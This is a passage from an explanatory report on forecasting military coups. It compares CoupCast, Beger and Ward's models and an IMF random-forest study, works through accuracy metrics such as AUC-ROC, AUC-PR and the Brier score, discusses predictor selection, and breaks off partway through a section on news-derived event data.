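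One Earth Future handed CoupCast to the University of Central Florida in December 2021, partly because its director had come to doubt that the forecasts affected policy. Jonathan Powell, co-creator of the Powell and Thyne coup list, now directs the project from the University of Kentucky and planned to relaunch it in spring 2025. In January 2026 CoupCast's web page still listed the relaunch as upcoming, and there is no sign that it has happened since. CoupCast's public estimates and REIGN's updates both stop in August 2021. Using REIGN for a current forecast therefore requires adding more than five years of data on leaders, elections and changes of government.

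### Two annual designs

Beger and Ward estimated the chances of a successful coup, *s*, and of a failed one, *f*, and then combined them:

risk of any attempt = 1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *f*).

If *s* is 2 percent and *f* is 4 percent, the risk of an attempt is 5.9 percent. That is close to Beger and Ward's 2017 forecast for Russia, which gave a 6 percent risk and odds of two to one that an attempt would fail. For Syria they estimated a 9 percent risk and odds of about four to one that an attempt would fail. The formula treats the two outcomes as independent, and Beger and Ward found that modelling all attempts directly was more accurate. They kept the formula because otherwise the three published probabilities would not have been consistent with each other.

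Their choice of predictors gave the United States an oddly high risk of 2 percent. It ranked 103rd of 161 countries, above almost all other rich democracies, because some of the models linked its relatively high infant mortality to coup risk. They left out data on the armed forces because it had too many gaps. For 2020, Predictive Heuristics switched to random forests alone, trained on data from 1960–2018, and added REIGN and two datasets on democracy and ethnic politics.

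Cebotari and colleagues reduced 86 variables to 55 predictors. They merged overlapping measures, such as separate counts of riots and strikes, and added one-year changes in many of the others. A country's growth rate and a sudden fall in that rate can therefore affect the forecast separately.

| | CoupCast | Beger and Ward, 2017 edition | Cebotari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row | Leader-month | Country-year | Country-year |
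| Countries | 201 in REIGN | 161 | 192 |
| Training data | From 1950, extended each year | 1960–2006 | 1970–2019 |
| Method | Random forest and regressions, merged by a further model | Lasso and random forest, averaged | Random forest, chosen over XGBoost |
| Missing data | Recent values projected | Small gaps filled, other rows dropped | Left to the algorithm |
| Forecast | Attempts | Attempts, successes and failures | Attempts |

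Beger and Ward published coup forecasts from random forests seven years before the IMF paper by Cebotari and colleagues, and CoupCast also used a random forest before that paper appeared. Cebotari and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, theirs is the first paper to apply machine learning to predicting coups. This may be true of formal research papers, since both earlier projects reported their methods mainly online.

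For a yearly assessment, Beger and Ward's 2020 edition is probably the easiest to rebuild, because they published its code and data. A sensible first step is to fit a logistic regression with five or six predictors to the same country-years. If the random forest doesn't forecast better than the regression as the training window rolls forward, its extra complexity isn't worth having.

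## Measuring how accurate a coup forecast is

Accuracy, the share of forecasts that turn out right, is the most familiar score for comparing models, but it is close to useless for coups because they are so rare. Beger and Ward tested the models behind their 2020 edition on about 1,500 country-years from 2010–19, of which 18 had a coup attempt. Forecasting "no coup" every time would have been right 98.8 percent of the time but missed every attempt. In *Predicting the coups of 2014*, Murphy (2014) quotes the political scientist Jay Ulfelder, whose annual forecasts inspired Beger and Ward's, calling "no coup" the safest bet for almost any country in almost any year.

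A useful model can even have lower accuracy than one that always predicts "no coup." *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (Beger, Dorff and Ward, 2014) forecasts a broader event, any unlawful change of leader, including successful revolts. This happened in 44 of the 25,748 country-months studied, so always predicting "no" would have been right 99.8 percent of the time. At one setting, the paper's model identified 22 of the 44 but also raised 2,199 false alarms, so its accuracy was 91.4 percent.

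### Precision and recall

Turning probabilities into yes-or-no predictions requires a threshold. The forecaster flags every country above it, and each flag is either a hit or a false alarm. Each country below it is either a miss or a correct negative. Three ratios of these counts do most of the work:

- recall = hits / (hits + misses)
- false-alarm rate = false alarms / (false alarms + correct negatives)
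- precision = hits / (hits + false alarms)

The model by Beger and colleagues had 22 hits, 22 misses and 2,199 false alarms, which gives a recall of 50 percent and a precision of 1 percent. At a higher threshold, it had only 4 hits and 77 false alarms, so recall fell to 9 percent and precision rose to 5 percent. Recall and precision therefore depend on the threshold as well as the model. The right threshold depends on how bad a missed coup is compared with a false alarm, which is for the people who act on the forecast to decide.

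### Scoring the whole ranking

Two measures avoid the choice of threshold by covering all of them. The ROC curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold falls from the highest forecast to the lowest. The area under it, AUC-ROC, equals the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen coup case above a randomly chosen non-coup case:

AUC-ROC = (correctly ordered pairs + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs,

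where each pair consists of one coup case and one non-coup case.

The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. A common way to calculate its area, AUC-PR, is to go down the ranked list and, at each coup, note the share of countries so far that had one:

AUC-PR ≈ average of the precision at each coup.

Suppose a model ranks ten countries by coup risk, and the ones in first and fourth place have coups. Pairing each coup country with each non-coup country gives 2 × 8 = 16 pairs. The first-place country outranks all eight non-coup countries and the fourth-place country outranks six, so AUC-ROC is 14/16, or 0.875. Precision is 1/1 at the first coup and 2/4 at the second, so AUC-PR, calculated as the average of the two, is 0.75.

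Adding 90 rich, stable democracies to the bottom of the list raises AUC-ROC to 194/196, or 0.99, because it counts every pair in which a coup country ranks above a country like Denmark. AUC-PR stays at 0.75, because the top of the list, where a user would look, hasn't changed. This is why Cranmer and Desmarais (2016), in *What can we Learn from Predictive Modeling?*, recommend AUC-PR for rare events. They go slightly too far when they write that a model which never predicts war would do well on the ROC criterion, since a model that gives every case the same forecast ties every pair and scores exactly 0.5.

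Random guessing scores 0.5 on AUC-ROC whatever the base rate, but on AUC-PR it scores roughly the base rate. An AUC-PR of 0.05 can therefore be respectable if the event is rare, and it is hard to interpret without knowing how common the event was in the test data.

### Beger and Ward's results

Predictive Heuristics gives these results for the 2010–19 test. The last column divides AUC-PR by the base rate.

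| Outcome | Country-years with the event | Base rate | AUC-ROC | AUC-PR | Improvement on guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any attempt | 18 | 0.012 | 0.810 | 0.047 | About 4 times |
| Successful coup | 10 | 0.007 | 0.781 | 0.043 | About 6 times |
| Failed attempt | 9 | 0.006 | 0.800 | 0.021 | About 3.5 times |

An AUC-ROC of 0.810 means that when a country-year with a coup attempt was paired with one without, the model gave the one with the attempt the higher risk about four times out of five. An AUC-PR of 0.047 means that when country-years were ranked from highest to lowest predicted risk, on average more than 95 percent of those listed down to a given coup attempt were false alarms.

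With only 18 cases, a standard approximation gives a margin of error of roughly 0.12 either side of 0.810, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.69 to 0.93. The IMF economists' average implies about 30 coup attempts in the decade. Some of those missing from the 18 cases probably shared a country-year with another attempt, and others may have occurred in countries that the model left out.

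The 2017 edition did about as well on 2007–16, with an AUC-ROC of 0.806 and an AUC-PR of 0.052. The two measures can rank the same models differently. Among the edition's component models for successful coups, lasso regression had a higher AUC-ROC than the random forest (0.766 to 0.725) but a lower AUC-PR (0.020 to 0.037). The forest probably put more of the coups near the top of its list, even though the lasso ordered the whole list better.

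The same lasso model had an AUC-PR of 0.088 when Beger and Ward cross-validated it on data up to 2006. Predictive Heuristics attributes part of the drop to coups becoming rarer. Because the AUC-PR of random guessing falls with the base rate, scores from different decades aren't comparable.

### One threshold, worked through

The areas don't tell a user how many alarms to expect. Suppose a model has a recall of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 25 percent, which is a plausible point on a ROC curve with an area of about 0.8. With *b* for the base rate,

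precision = (recall × *b*) / (recall × *b* + false-alarm rate × (1 − *b*)).

For *b* = 0.012, that is 0.0096 / (0.0096 + 0.247), or about 3.7 percent. Over 1,500 country-years, the model would flag about 385, of which about 14 had an attempt. In a typical year, it would flag about 38 of 150 countries, and one or two of those would have an attempt.

The flags are still informative, because a coup is more than ten times as likely in a flagged country (3.7 percent) as in an unflagged one (0.3 percent). Accuracy does not reflect this, since the model would be right only 75 percent of the time, while predicting "no coup" everywhere would be right 98.8 percent of the time.

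Precision also changes with the base rate, even if the model stays the same. In the 1960s, when perhaps 10 percent of country-years had a coup attempt, the same recall and false-alarm rate would have given a precision of 26 percent.

Ulfelder's 2014 forecast is a real example with somewhat better figures. The Dish's *Calculating The Coup Odds* (2014) quotes him as expecting nearly 80 percent of the countries with coup attempts that year to be in the top fifth of his ranking. If four countries had attempts, about three would be in the top fifth. According to Murphy, that group contains 40 countries, so the precision would be around 8 percent.

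Changing the statistical method is unlikely to solve this. The Monkey Cage's *International Security* (2012) quotes a paper by Ulfelder on a tournament that compared techniques for forecasting political upheaval. Most techniques produced similar forecasts when modellers had the same theory and data. They separated high-risk from low-risk cases well, but none was very precise.

### Calibration and the Brier score

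AUC-ROC and AUC-PR depend only on the order of the forecasts. Halving a set of accurate probabilities would make them far too low but leave both scores unchanged. Calibration is a separate measure of whether events rated at 4 percent happen about 4 percent of the time. The usual check is to group forecasts of similar size and compare the average forecast in each group with the share that had a coup. With 18 events, there is room for only three or four groups.

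A cruder check is to add up all the countries' probabilities for a year, which gives the expected number of countries with an attempt, and see whether that total is realistic. The total in *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017?* (Ward and Beger, 2017) was about five, which Ward and Beger said was probably too high. There had been two to four attempts a year since 2001, but their models were trained mostly on decades with five to ten a year.

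The standard fix is to multiply every country's odds by the same factor until the forecast total matches the recent rate. Lowering the total from five to three takes a factor of roughly 0.6. Burundi, at the top of the list with 12 percent, would drop to about 7.6 percent. Every country would keep its rank, so neither AUC would change.

The Brier score covers ranking and calibration at once. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome:

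Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the forecast and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A 10 percent forecast scores 0.01 if no coup follows and 0.81 if one does.

For rare events, even bad forecasts have very low Brier scores. At a base rate of 0.012, always forecasting zero scores 0.0120, and always forecasting the base rate scores 0.01186. Modellers therefore report a skill score, 1 − (model's Brier score / base-rate forecast's Brier score), which is 0 for a model no better than the base-rate forecast and 1 for a perfect one. If the model from the worked threshold forecasts 3.7 percent for flagged countries and 0.3 percent for the rest, its Brier score is 0.01163 and its skill score is about 0.02. The flagged countries are a quarter of the total and have four-fifths of the coups, but the skill score is low because even the model's high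 forecasts are far from 100 percent.

### The IMF test on 2020–22

Cebotari and colleagues tested their model on the three years they had set aside and got an AUC-ROC of 0.878. They also averaged each country's forecasts over the three years and listed the 25 countries with the highest averages. The list included nine of the ten countries that had coups, including all those in sub-Saharan Africa, but missed Myanmar.

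Nine out of 25 is a precision of 36 percent, about ten times 3.7 percent. How impressive that is depends partly on how many countries the model scored. The sample has 192 countries, and 25 would be the top 13 percent of them. But Cebotari and colleagues describe the 25 as lying above the 80th percentile, which fits a list of about 125 better. If the model scored 192 countries, its 16 false alarms give a false-alarm rate of 9 percent, and its precision is seven times the base rate. If it scored 125, the false-alarm rate is 14 percent and the precision is 4.5 times the base rate.

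Most of the gap between 36 and 3.7 percent comes from the length of the window. If the flagged countries had a 36 percent chance over three years, their annual risk was about 14 percent. The chart also includes coups up to 8 September 2023, although the last forecasts are for 2022, so Gabon's coup in the summer of 2023 appears to count as a hit. Over that longer window, a 36 percent chance implies an annual risk of about 11 percent. The rest of the gap is unsurprising because the IMF list is shorter than the one in the worked example and coups were more frequent in 2020–23 than in the 2010s.

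When Beger and colleagues converted their monthly forecasts into annual ones, precision on the test data rose from 7 to 44 percent, recall from 25 to 50 percent, and AUC-ROC from 0.839 to 0.959. If an alarm is raised in March and the leader falls in May, the alarm counts as false in a monthly forecast but correct in an annual one.

The IMF window can also make the forecast look more accurate by including information about a coup in the data used to forecast it. Cebotari and colleagues updated the predictors every year, so the forecast for 2021 draws on data from 2020. Mali had a coup in August 2020, and time since the last coup was the strongest predictor when they fitted the model to 2000–19. That coup therefore probably raised Mali's forecasts for 2021 and 2022, and so raised the average for the whole window, which is then counted as having predicted the coup. A cleaner test would rank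 countries using only data up to 2019 and count the coups that followed.

These results don't show that the IMF model is worse than Beger and Ward's. The two tests cover different years and countries, and each includes so few coups that the difference between 0.878 and 0.810 is well within the margin of error.

### Ranking countries and timing coups

Cebotari and colleagues write that their model picks up differences in countries' structural fundamentals "more than time-bound stressors". This means it is better at identifying which countries are at risk than when they are at risk.

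AUC-ROC can't separate a model's ability to identify risky countries from its ability to predict when coups will happen. For example, a model might cover ten countries over ten years and give one country a 10 percent risk every year and the others 1 percent. If the only coup happens in the risky country in year six, the model ranks that country-year above all 90 from the safe countries and ties it with the other nine from the risky one. Ties count as half, so the model's AUC-ROC is (90 + 4.5) / 99, or 0.95. But its forecasts never change, so they contain no information about timing.

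A modeller can test how well a model predicts the timing of coups by comparing only years from the same country. For each country that had a coup, the modeller measures how often the coup year got a higher forecast than the quiet years. The constant model scores 0.5 on this test, the same as guessing.

In a blog post mainly about civil war, Beger illustrates the difficulty by comparing Denmark and Mauritania. Income and type of government make it easy to tell which country is at greater risk, but they hardly change from year to year, and forecasting changes in risk requires predictors that change too. Some annual forecasts do change. In Ward and Beger's retrospective test, Turkey wasn't a high risk for 2015 but jumped to 26th place for 2016, the year of its failed coup. To improve on such forecasts, forecasters usually turn to monthly data on events such as protests and clashes.

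The student researchers at LSE tried to capture timing with a z-score, which measures how many standard deviations a country's risk is above its own historical average. Haiti's predicted probability in 2024 was about 0.3, which they considered low, but its z-score was 1.57. The prime minister lost power within weeks, which they count as a coup.

One case chosen after the event is weak evidence. If z-scores followed a normal distribution, about nine of the study's 150 countries (6 percent) would exceed 1.57 in any year, and nearly all of them would be false alarms. The example also raises a question about calibration, because an annual risk of 30 percent would be among the highest in the world. If 0.3 is low on the study's scale, its numbers can't be read as probabilities.

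### Baselines

A model's score means little unless it is compared with a simpler forecast's score on the same countries and years. Any serious model should at least beat a forecast that assigns the base rate to every country and year, which has an AUC-ROC of 0.5, an AUC-PR equal to the base rate and a Brier skill score of zero.

The second baseline, which is harder to beat, is a logistic regression based on the number of coup attempts in the past ten years and income per person. Even a rule that uses only coup history could score roughly 0.75 on AUC-ROC. If all new attempts happened in the half of the world's countries that have already had a coup, rating those countries as risky and all others as safe would give a recall of 100 percent and a false-alarm rate of about 50 percent. The assumption favors the rule, since some countries have their first coup, but most of the 491 attempts on Powell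 and Thyne's list were repeats. A model that reaches 0.81 with dozens of predictors may score only a few hundredths higher than one that uses coup history alone.

Cranmer and Desmarais argue that a baseline should use only the past record of the event being forecast. In their tests on wars and other conflicts between states, models built only on past conflicts generally beat those built on outside predictors such as trade and democracy. Adding those predictors to the past-conflict models generally made the forecasts worse. Coups may differ, but the result is a good reason to run the same comparison for coups before collecting dozens of variables.

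### Human forecasters

The third baseline is human forecasters, who know things that annual data leave out, such as a quarrel between a president and his generals. Their forecasts count only if they wrote them down in advance because, as Predictive Heuristics points out, area experts tend to call a forecast obvious once they know the outcome.

The best public record of coup forecasts covers Africa as a whole. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will there be a successful coup d'état in Africa* (2024), a question on a crowd-forecasting site, ran from 29 August 2024 until Madagascar's coup in October 2025. It asked about the next six months, scored each successive period separately, and drew 95 participants. The crowd's final forecasts for the first seven periods ranged from 41 to 54 percent, and none was followed by a successful coup within its six-month window. The forecast had fallen to 28 percent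 when Madagascar's army took over.

Those eight final forecasts have a Brier score of 0.27, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50 percent every time but better than a forecast based on recent history. The question's background text lists nine successful African coups between 2020 and August 2024. If coups came at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in six months would be 1 − e^(−0.96), or 62 percent, and forecasting that every time would have scored 0.35. The crowd was right to expect fewer coups than in 2020–23, though it had moved furthest towards "no" just before one happened.

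These scores deserve little weight because the eight six-month windows overlap, amounting to about two independent tests, and there was only one coup. To compare a model with the crowd, a modeller would have to combine the country forecasts into one for the continent and issue it on the same day as the crowd's forecast, for the same event. The events currently differ because the RAND question also counts self-coups.

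The public forecasting site Metaculus also has forecasts for single countries. In a January 2025 copy of its question *Which of these nations will experience a successful coup d'etat before 2040?*, the crowd gave Haiti a 69 percent chance and Mali 68 percent. Over 15 years, Mali's figure works out to about 7 percent a year, similar to the highest risks in statistical models once failed attempts are excluded. But the whole list can't be scored until 2040.

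Combining people and models may produce more accurate forecasts than using either alone. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that combined human and machine forecasts. The team built it for a competition organised by IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, in which 1,085 users forecast 398 questions over eight months. The combined forecasts were more accurate than a human-only baseline. Most of the machine forecasts extended time series such as prices and interest rates, and only 177 of the questions had suitable data. The models for other questions, including whether leaders would resign, covered few of them or performed poorly. The result is encouraging for forecasting in general, but it doesn't establish that a coup model would improve a crowd's forecasts of coups.

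## Choosing predictors that work on new data

A model with dozens of predictors may beat a forecast based on coup history alone by only a few hundredths of AUC-ROC, so many of them must add little. Published research is an unreliable guide to which ones, because most studies of coups test whether a variable is statistically significant in past data, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce so strong a link. Forecasters need to know whether the variable improves forecasts of coups that the model hasn't seen.

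Economic growth has a statistically significant link to coups but predicts them poorly on its own. Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, fitted a model to the Cline Center's coups from 1950 to 2021. Their estimate for growth is four times its standard error, where about two is the usual threshold for significance. Yet in their model a ten-point fall in the growth rate, a severe slump, would raise an 8 percent risk to only about 10 percent. Growth per person averaged 1.9 percent in quiet years, 0.2 percent in years with a failed coup and −2.1 percent in years with a successful one, but the wide variation within each group makes the groups overlap heavily. If growth rates in each group follow a bell curve, ranking country-years by growth alone would give an AUC-ROC of only about 0.59.

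### Removing a variable and refitting

The direct test is to see how much worse the forecasts get without the variable:

1. Fit the full model on the early years and score its forecasts for later years, rolling the training window forward.
2. Remove one predictor, choose the settings again, refit on the same years and score the same later years.
3. Subtract the second score from the first, for AUC-PR and the Brier skill score as well as AUC-ROC.
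4. Repeat the comparison on many random samples of countries. If the gain vanishes whenever Mali is left out, the predictor has mostly helped with Mali.

Removing a predictor to see whether forecasts get worse can mislead when predictors overlap. Removing either income or infant mortality may not make forecasts worse, because the other carries almost the same information. That doesn't mean poverty is irrelevant, so it makes sense to remove related predictors as a group as well as one by one. Random forests also give slightly different results each time, so a modeller should average several runs before trusting a gain of 0.01.

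Few researchers who study the causes of coups run this test. Their results are still useful for deciding which variables to try first.

### Sixty-six candidates

*When to Expect a Coup D'État?* (Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt, 2016) is the broadest comparison. It tests 66 factors from 42 earlier studies on monthly data for 164 countries from 1952 to 2011. The earlier studies differed widely in the variables they included, and even the most common, income per person, appeared in fewer than 80 percent of them. A researcher who can choose control variables freely can often find a combination that favours a preferred theory.

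Extreme bounds analysis deals with this by trying the combinations systematically. Each regression has the form

coup = seven standard variables + the variable under test + up to three others + error.

The seven standard variables are income, growth, democracy, whether the country has had a coup before, and three terms for the time since the last one. Each regression also includes up to three of the remaining 58 candidates, which makes more than 32,000 regressions for each variable tested. Gassebner and colleagues ran over three million in total because they did everything twice, first comparing countries within a world region and then comparing each country only with itself at other times.

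In the original version of the method, a variable passes only if its lowest estimate minus two standard errors and its highest estimate plus two standard errors have the same sign. A variable can therefore fail because of one odd regression among 32,000. Gassebner and colleagues used a less strict rule, passing a variable if more than 90 percent of the distribution of its estimates, averaged over all the regressions, lay on one side of zero.

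Slow economic growth, a previous coup and a short time since the last coup all passed in the first round. Eight of the 59 additional variables also passed, but only government crises met a stricter 95 percent threshold. Purges, general strikes, repression and general instability were associated with more coups, while secure property rights and democratic neighbours were associated with fewer. Population growth was also associated with fewer coups, which surprised the team because a 1974 study of Africa had found the opposite. Civil war and riots passed in the second round.

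Income and democracy failed in both rounds, but that is a poor reason to drop them from a forecast. Gassebner and colleagues warn that a variable that fails so strict a test may still matter. Their regressions also allow only straight-line effects, and democracy's effect probably isn't a straight line. If coups are most common in regimes between full democracy and full autocracy, a yes-or-no variable for democracy will average the two extremes and show no effect. *Coups* (2025), a theoretical paper, similarly predicts more coups where a leader depends on a small or intermediate-sized coalition of supporters.

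Some of the variables that passed may partly reflect the effects of coups. Gassebner and colleagues lag growth by a year but appear not to lag yearly counts of government crises, purges and strikes, and a coup often brings a government crisis with it. Extreme bounds analysis also fits every regression to the whole period, so a variable that passes still has to go through the removal test.

### What drives the IMF model

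Cebotari and colleagues used Shapley values to find out which of their 55 predictors mattered. Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here they divide the gap between one country's forecast and the average forecast among the predictors.

Suppose a model's average forecast is 2.6 percent. For a hypothetical country with a recent coup and weak growth, it forecasts 6 percent given only the coup, 4 percent given only the weak growth and 12 percent given both. Adding the coup first raises the forecast by 3.4 points, and adding growth then raises it by 6. Adding growth first raises it by 1.4 points, and adding the coup then raises it by 8. Averaged over the two orders, the coup adds 5.7 points and growth adds 3.7, which together make up the 9.4-point gap between the country's forecast and the average.

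With *n* predictors, the same average for predictor *k* is

φₖ = Σ [ |S|! (*n* − |S| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ f(S ∪ {*k*}) − f(S) ].

S is any set of predictors that leaves out *k*, |S| is the number of predictors in S, and f(S) is the forecast given only those predictors. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings of the predictors in which exactly those in S come before *k*.

For 1970–2019, a young population and recent coups contributed most to predicted coup risk, followed by low income, weak growth, instability, conflict and a low degree of democracy. Most of these effects level off. Risk stops falling with income above about $2,500 per person, adjusted for local prices, and with growth above 5 or 6 percent. After a coup, a country's estimated risk drops markedly only after about 23 years without another. Food inflation above 10 to 15 percent raises risk, and inflation matters most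 in the regional models for sub-Saharan Africa and for the Middle East and Central Asia. Weak governance matters more after 2000 than before.

A fall in growth raises the estimated risk of a coup much more in countries that are poor, unequal or undemocratic, or that have had a coup recently, and a recovery lowers it faster there. In rich and well-governed countries, the estimate barely changes in either case.

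Niger and Gabon both had coups in the summer of 2023, and their 2022 forecasts show how similar scores can have different sources. In both forecasts, recent coups, weak growth and a young population were among the main contributors. Conflict and instability also raised Niger's estimate, as did coups in neighbouring countries, while inequality, weak democracy and poor governance raised Gabon's. Someone advising the two governments would want to know this difference, but the probability alone doesn't show it.

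Shapley values explain a model's forecasts whether or not they are right. Cebotari and colleagues calculated these rankings on the years they had used for training, so a high rank means that the forest relied on a predictor, but its forecasts might be just as good without it. Overlapping predictors also split the credit, which can make each look unimportant. Age structure, the top-ranked predictor, overlaps closely with income, and it changes too slowly to help much with predicting when a coup will happen.

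### The LSE students' different answer

The master's students at LSE got a different ranking using data on 150 countries from 1980 to 2024. Military influence in government came first, with more than six times the importance of the next variable. A coup in the past five years was associated with an estimated risk about ten percentage points higher. Growth, inflation and poverty were weak predictors on their own. Strong judicial constraints on the executive were associated with more coups, which the students tentatively attributed to rulers using the courts as weapons.

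This is a student project, summarised by its authors for a general audience, so it deserves less weight than the other two studies. The disagreement over economics is still worth explaining, and it has several likely causes.

The two teams started with different lists of candidate predictors. The IMF list includes military spending and the size of the armed forces, but apparently no direct measure of soldiers' role in government. The students also think that a bad economy raises risk mainly by weakening institutions, for instance when a government can no longer pay its army. When one predictor acts through another like this, a model that includes both will attribute most of the effect to the later one, and the economy will look unimportant. The IMF model leaves out the later one, so it will attribute the effect to the economy.

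Military influence may also be partly a record of past coups, since soldiers who seize power then sit in government. It needs careful lagging for the same reason that Mali's government type did. The students also used the Cline Center's broader coup list, and their data start a decade later. The later start matters because Cebotari and colleagues found that economic instability contributed most from the 1970s to the 1990s and that political instability has mattered more since.

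| Predictor | Gassebner and colleagues | Cebotari and colleagues | LSE students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent coups | Passes | Near the top | Among the top four |
| Weak growth | Passes | Near the top | Weak on its own |
| Low income | Fails | Near the top | Poverty weak, except in hybrid regimes |
| Democracy | Fails | Lower risk at both extremes | Declines raise risk, hybrids most exposed |
| The military | Spending, size and coup-proofing fail | Rising spending lowers risk, mainly since 2000 | Influence in government ranks first |

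Only coup history does well in all three. Beger and colleagues trace the disagreement over the military to 1984 work on African coups, which found that both economic factors and the politicisation of the army mattered.

### Predictors that researchers still dispute

Cebotari and colleagues found that 65 percent of coups came within five years after a coup in an adjacent country, and 46 percent within two. Chance alone could produce a five-year figure this high. If a country has four neighbours, each with a 5 percent annual risk, and no coup influences another, the chance of at least one next door in five years is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 percent. For two years it is 34 percent, so there may be some extra clustering over short periods. According to Gassebner and colleagues, an earlier extreme bounds analysis by Miller, Joseph and Ohl found no contagion under any definition of closeness, although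 strikes and protests did seem to spread.

Forecasters don't need to know whether one coup helps cause another, because data on coups in neighboring countries may improve a forecast even if those coups only reflect conditions the countries share. The removal test will show whether the data improve the forecast.

The link between military spending and coup risk is not consistent. In the IMF results, spending increases go with lower risk, perhaps because they keep officers content, and cuts go with higher risk. The LSE students found that rising spending goes with more coups in hybrid regimes. Both could be true, because governments that fear a coup often spend more on soldiers. Higher spending can then reflect both the danger of a coup and the attempt to prevent one.

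This problem is worse for coup-proofing, such as splitting the armed forces into rival units. Baker and colleagues expected coup-proofing to be associated with stronger regimes but found the opposite, though the estimate is only borderline significant in some versions of the analysis. They suggest that it is a symptom of risk, because governments adopt it when they already face a high chance of removal. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) starts from the finding that the success of coup-proofing depends on timing, since dividing an army can provoke the retaliation it is meant to prevent. A forecaster can still use coup-proofing as a predictor, but should not tell a government that ending it would lower the risk.

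Elections are attractive predictors because governments announce them in advance and they change coup risk within a year. Fiji had two coups in 1987 after an election that April brought in a new government. A yearly variable that describes the country at the end of 1986 would miss that change. As the Ghana example showed, an election variable should include only elections already scheduled when the forecast is made.

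Leader tenure has a related flaw. A successful coup resets it to zero, so it partly duplicates the time since the last coup. Regime age has a similar problem. In Baker and colleagues' data, it averaged 17 years in quiet country-years and under six in those with a successful coup. Older regimes have fewer coups in their model, but had slightly more when Gassebner and colleagues compared each country with itself over time. Leader tenure is worth trying in a monthly model that already includes coup history.

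### Plotters choose their moment

Researchers see only the coups that somebody decided to attempt. Plotters who expect to fail mostly stay at home, so the recorded attempts are a selected sample. Gassebner and colleagues write the decision as a bet:

expected gain = *p* × *B* + (1 − *p*) × *C*,

where *p* is the chance of success, *B* the payoff from winning and *C* the payoff from failing, which is negative. If doing nothing is worth zero, a coup makes sense only when *p* exceeds the cost of failure divided by the sum of that cost and the benefit of success. When the two are equal, *p* must be above 50 percent. When failure costs four times as much as success brings, it must be above 80 percent.

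The overall success rate of coups has stayed near one-half while attempts have become much rarer. Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, argues that the rate reflects the plotters' own ratio of risk to reward and does not measure how strong the regimes were. If regimes grew harder to overthrow, plotters would wait for better opportunities, so there would be fewer attempts but about the same success rate.

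One way to handle this is to model coup attempts and their outcomes together. *coups and regimes* and the dissertation *Leadership Transitions and Survival* use a double probit, which has one equation for whether an attempt happens and another for whether it succeeds. The model allows the unmeasured influences on the two to be related. The dissertation reports that the expected chance of success significantly affects whether anyone attempts a coup.

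Baker and colleagues build the joint model from game theory. Each potential participant gets an imprecise signal of the regime's strength and joins if the regime looks weak enough, and the coup succeeds if enough people join. In the simplest version, the regime falls if its strength is below *b*/(1 + *b*), where *b* is the benefit of winning relative to the cost of failing. Raising *b* from 1 to 3 raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75, so a larger relative benefit makes both attempts and success more likely.

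One study found that income, growth, democracy and the regime's age mainly affect whether a coup is attempted. The evidence on whether attempts succeed was much weaker, because only 839 of the 10,764 country-years had an attempt. Adding economic and coup-proofing data cut the total to 5,076 country-years, and adding protest data cut it to 3,243.

Their model leaves out part of the selection problem, however. It assumes that an attempt happens whenever the benefit is positive, however strong the regime is, so an army that looks loyal deters nobody. It also assumes that coup-proofing affects a regime's strength but not the desire to overthrow it, even though coup-proofing risks provoking officers. Of the 839 attempts, 198 are "conspiratorial", and all of those failed. Many were probably plots that the authorities stopped early, so the model is partly a model of arrests.

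Selection is not a major obstacle to forecasting attempts, because the model only needs to capture what plotters tend to do under given conditions. It matters more when those conditions change. Suppose plotters would lose as much from failure as they would gain from success, so they act only when their chance of success is above 50 percent. If AI tools raise that chance from 40 to 60 percent, a coup that nobody would have tried now goes ahead. If the tools instead help the government enough to deter a coup, no attempt appears in the data. In both cases the number of attempts changes, but the success rate could stay much the same.

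### The standard for a new AI variable

A measure of AI, such as how widely a government uses it, should meet the same standard as any other predictor. Four requirements follow from the problems above.

A predictor has to vary among the countries with a serious coup risk. If almost all of them score near the bottom, it separates Mali from Norway, which income already does, but not Mali from Malawi. It should also change differently over time in different countries, because a score that rises everywhere at once carries little more information than the year.

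A predictor needs a long enough record. Gassebner and colleagues' regressions that included property rights had about 15,000 country-months on average, compared with roughly 48,000 for most variables. Even that shorter record covered far more coups than any AI measure could today.

A predictor's value must also have been available before the forecast period, which rules out an index that experts revise after a coup or publish two years late.

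Last, a measure of AI adoption must improve forecasts that already use income and past coups. Governments in rich countries tend to adopt AI sooner and have fewer coups, so on its own the measure would be associated with fewer coups even if AI had no effect on them.

No measure of AI adoption can yet be shown to predict coups in new data, because there have been too few attempts. As a rough calculation, suppose a measure started in 2020 and there are about twenty coup attempts to test it on. Suppose also that the quarter of countries with the highest scores face twice the risk of the rest. Those countries would be expected to have eight of the twenty attempts, compared with five if the measure were useless. But a useless measure would produce eight or more about one time in ten, so even a true doubling of risk would be hard to tell from luck. Fifty attempts would usually be enough to show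 the difference, but at four a year they would take more than twelve years to accumulate.

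## Forecasting weeks ahead with event data and news

Most predictors that still work on new data, such as coup history and income, change slowly, so they are better at predicting where a coup is likely than when. To forecast weeks ahead, modellers add data that can change from one month to the next, mainly counts of protests, threats, arrests and clashes reported in the news.

### Turning news into data

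Event data record who did what to whom, where and when. Software produces most of them. Given the report "Police in Conakry fired tear gas at opposition supporters on Tuesday", the software identifies the two parties and the place, converts "Tuesday" into a date, and picks a code for the action from a fixed list. CAMEO, a widely used list, has 20 broad types of action, from public statements to mass violence, and many narrower ones, such as code 154 for mobilising armed forces.

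Modellers then count events by country and month. Beger and colleagues sorted CAMEO's event types into verbal cooperation, material cooperation, verbal conflict and material conflict. They counted dissidents' threats against the government separately from the government's threats against dissidents, and dropped events that crossed a border.

Four datasets cover most of the world:

| Dataset | Coded by | Updates | Main drawback for coup forecasting |
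|---|---|---|---|
| ICEWS (Integrated Crisis Early Warning System) | Software | Ended in 2023 | Can only supply past data |
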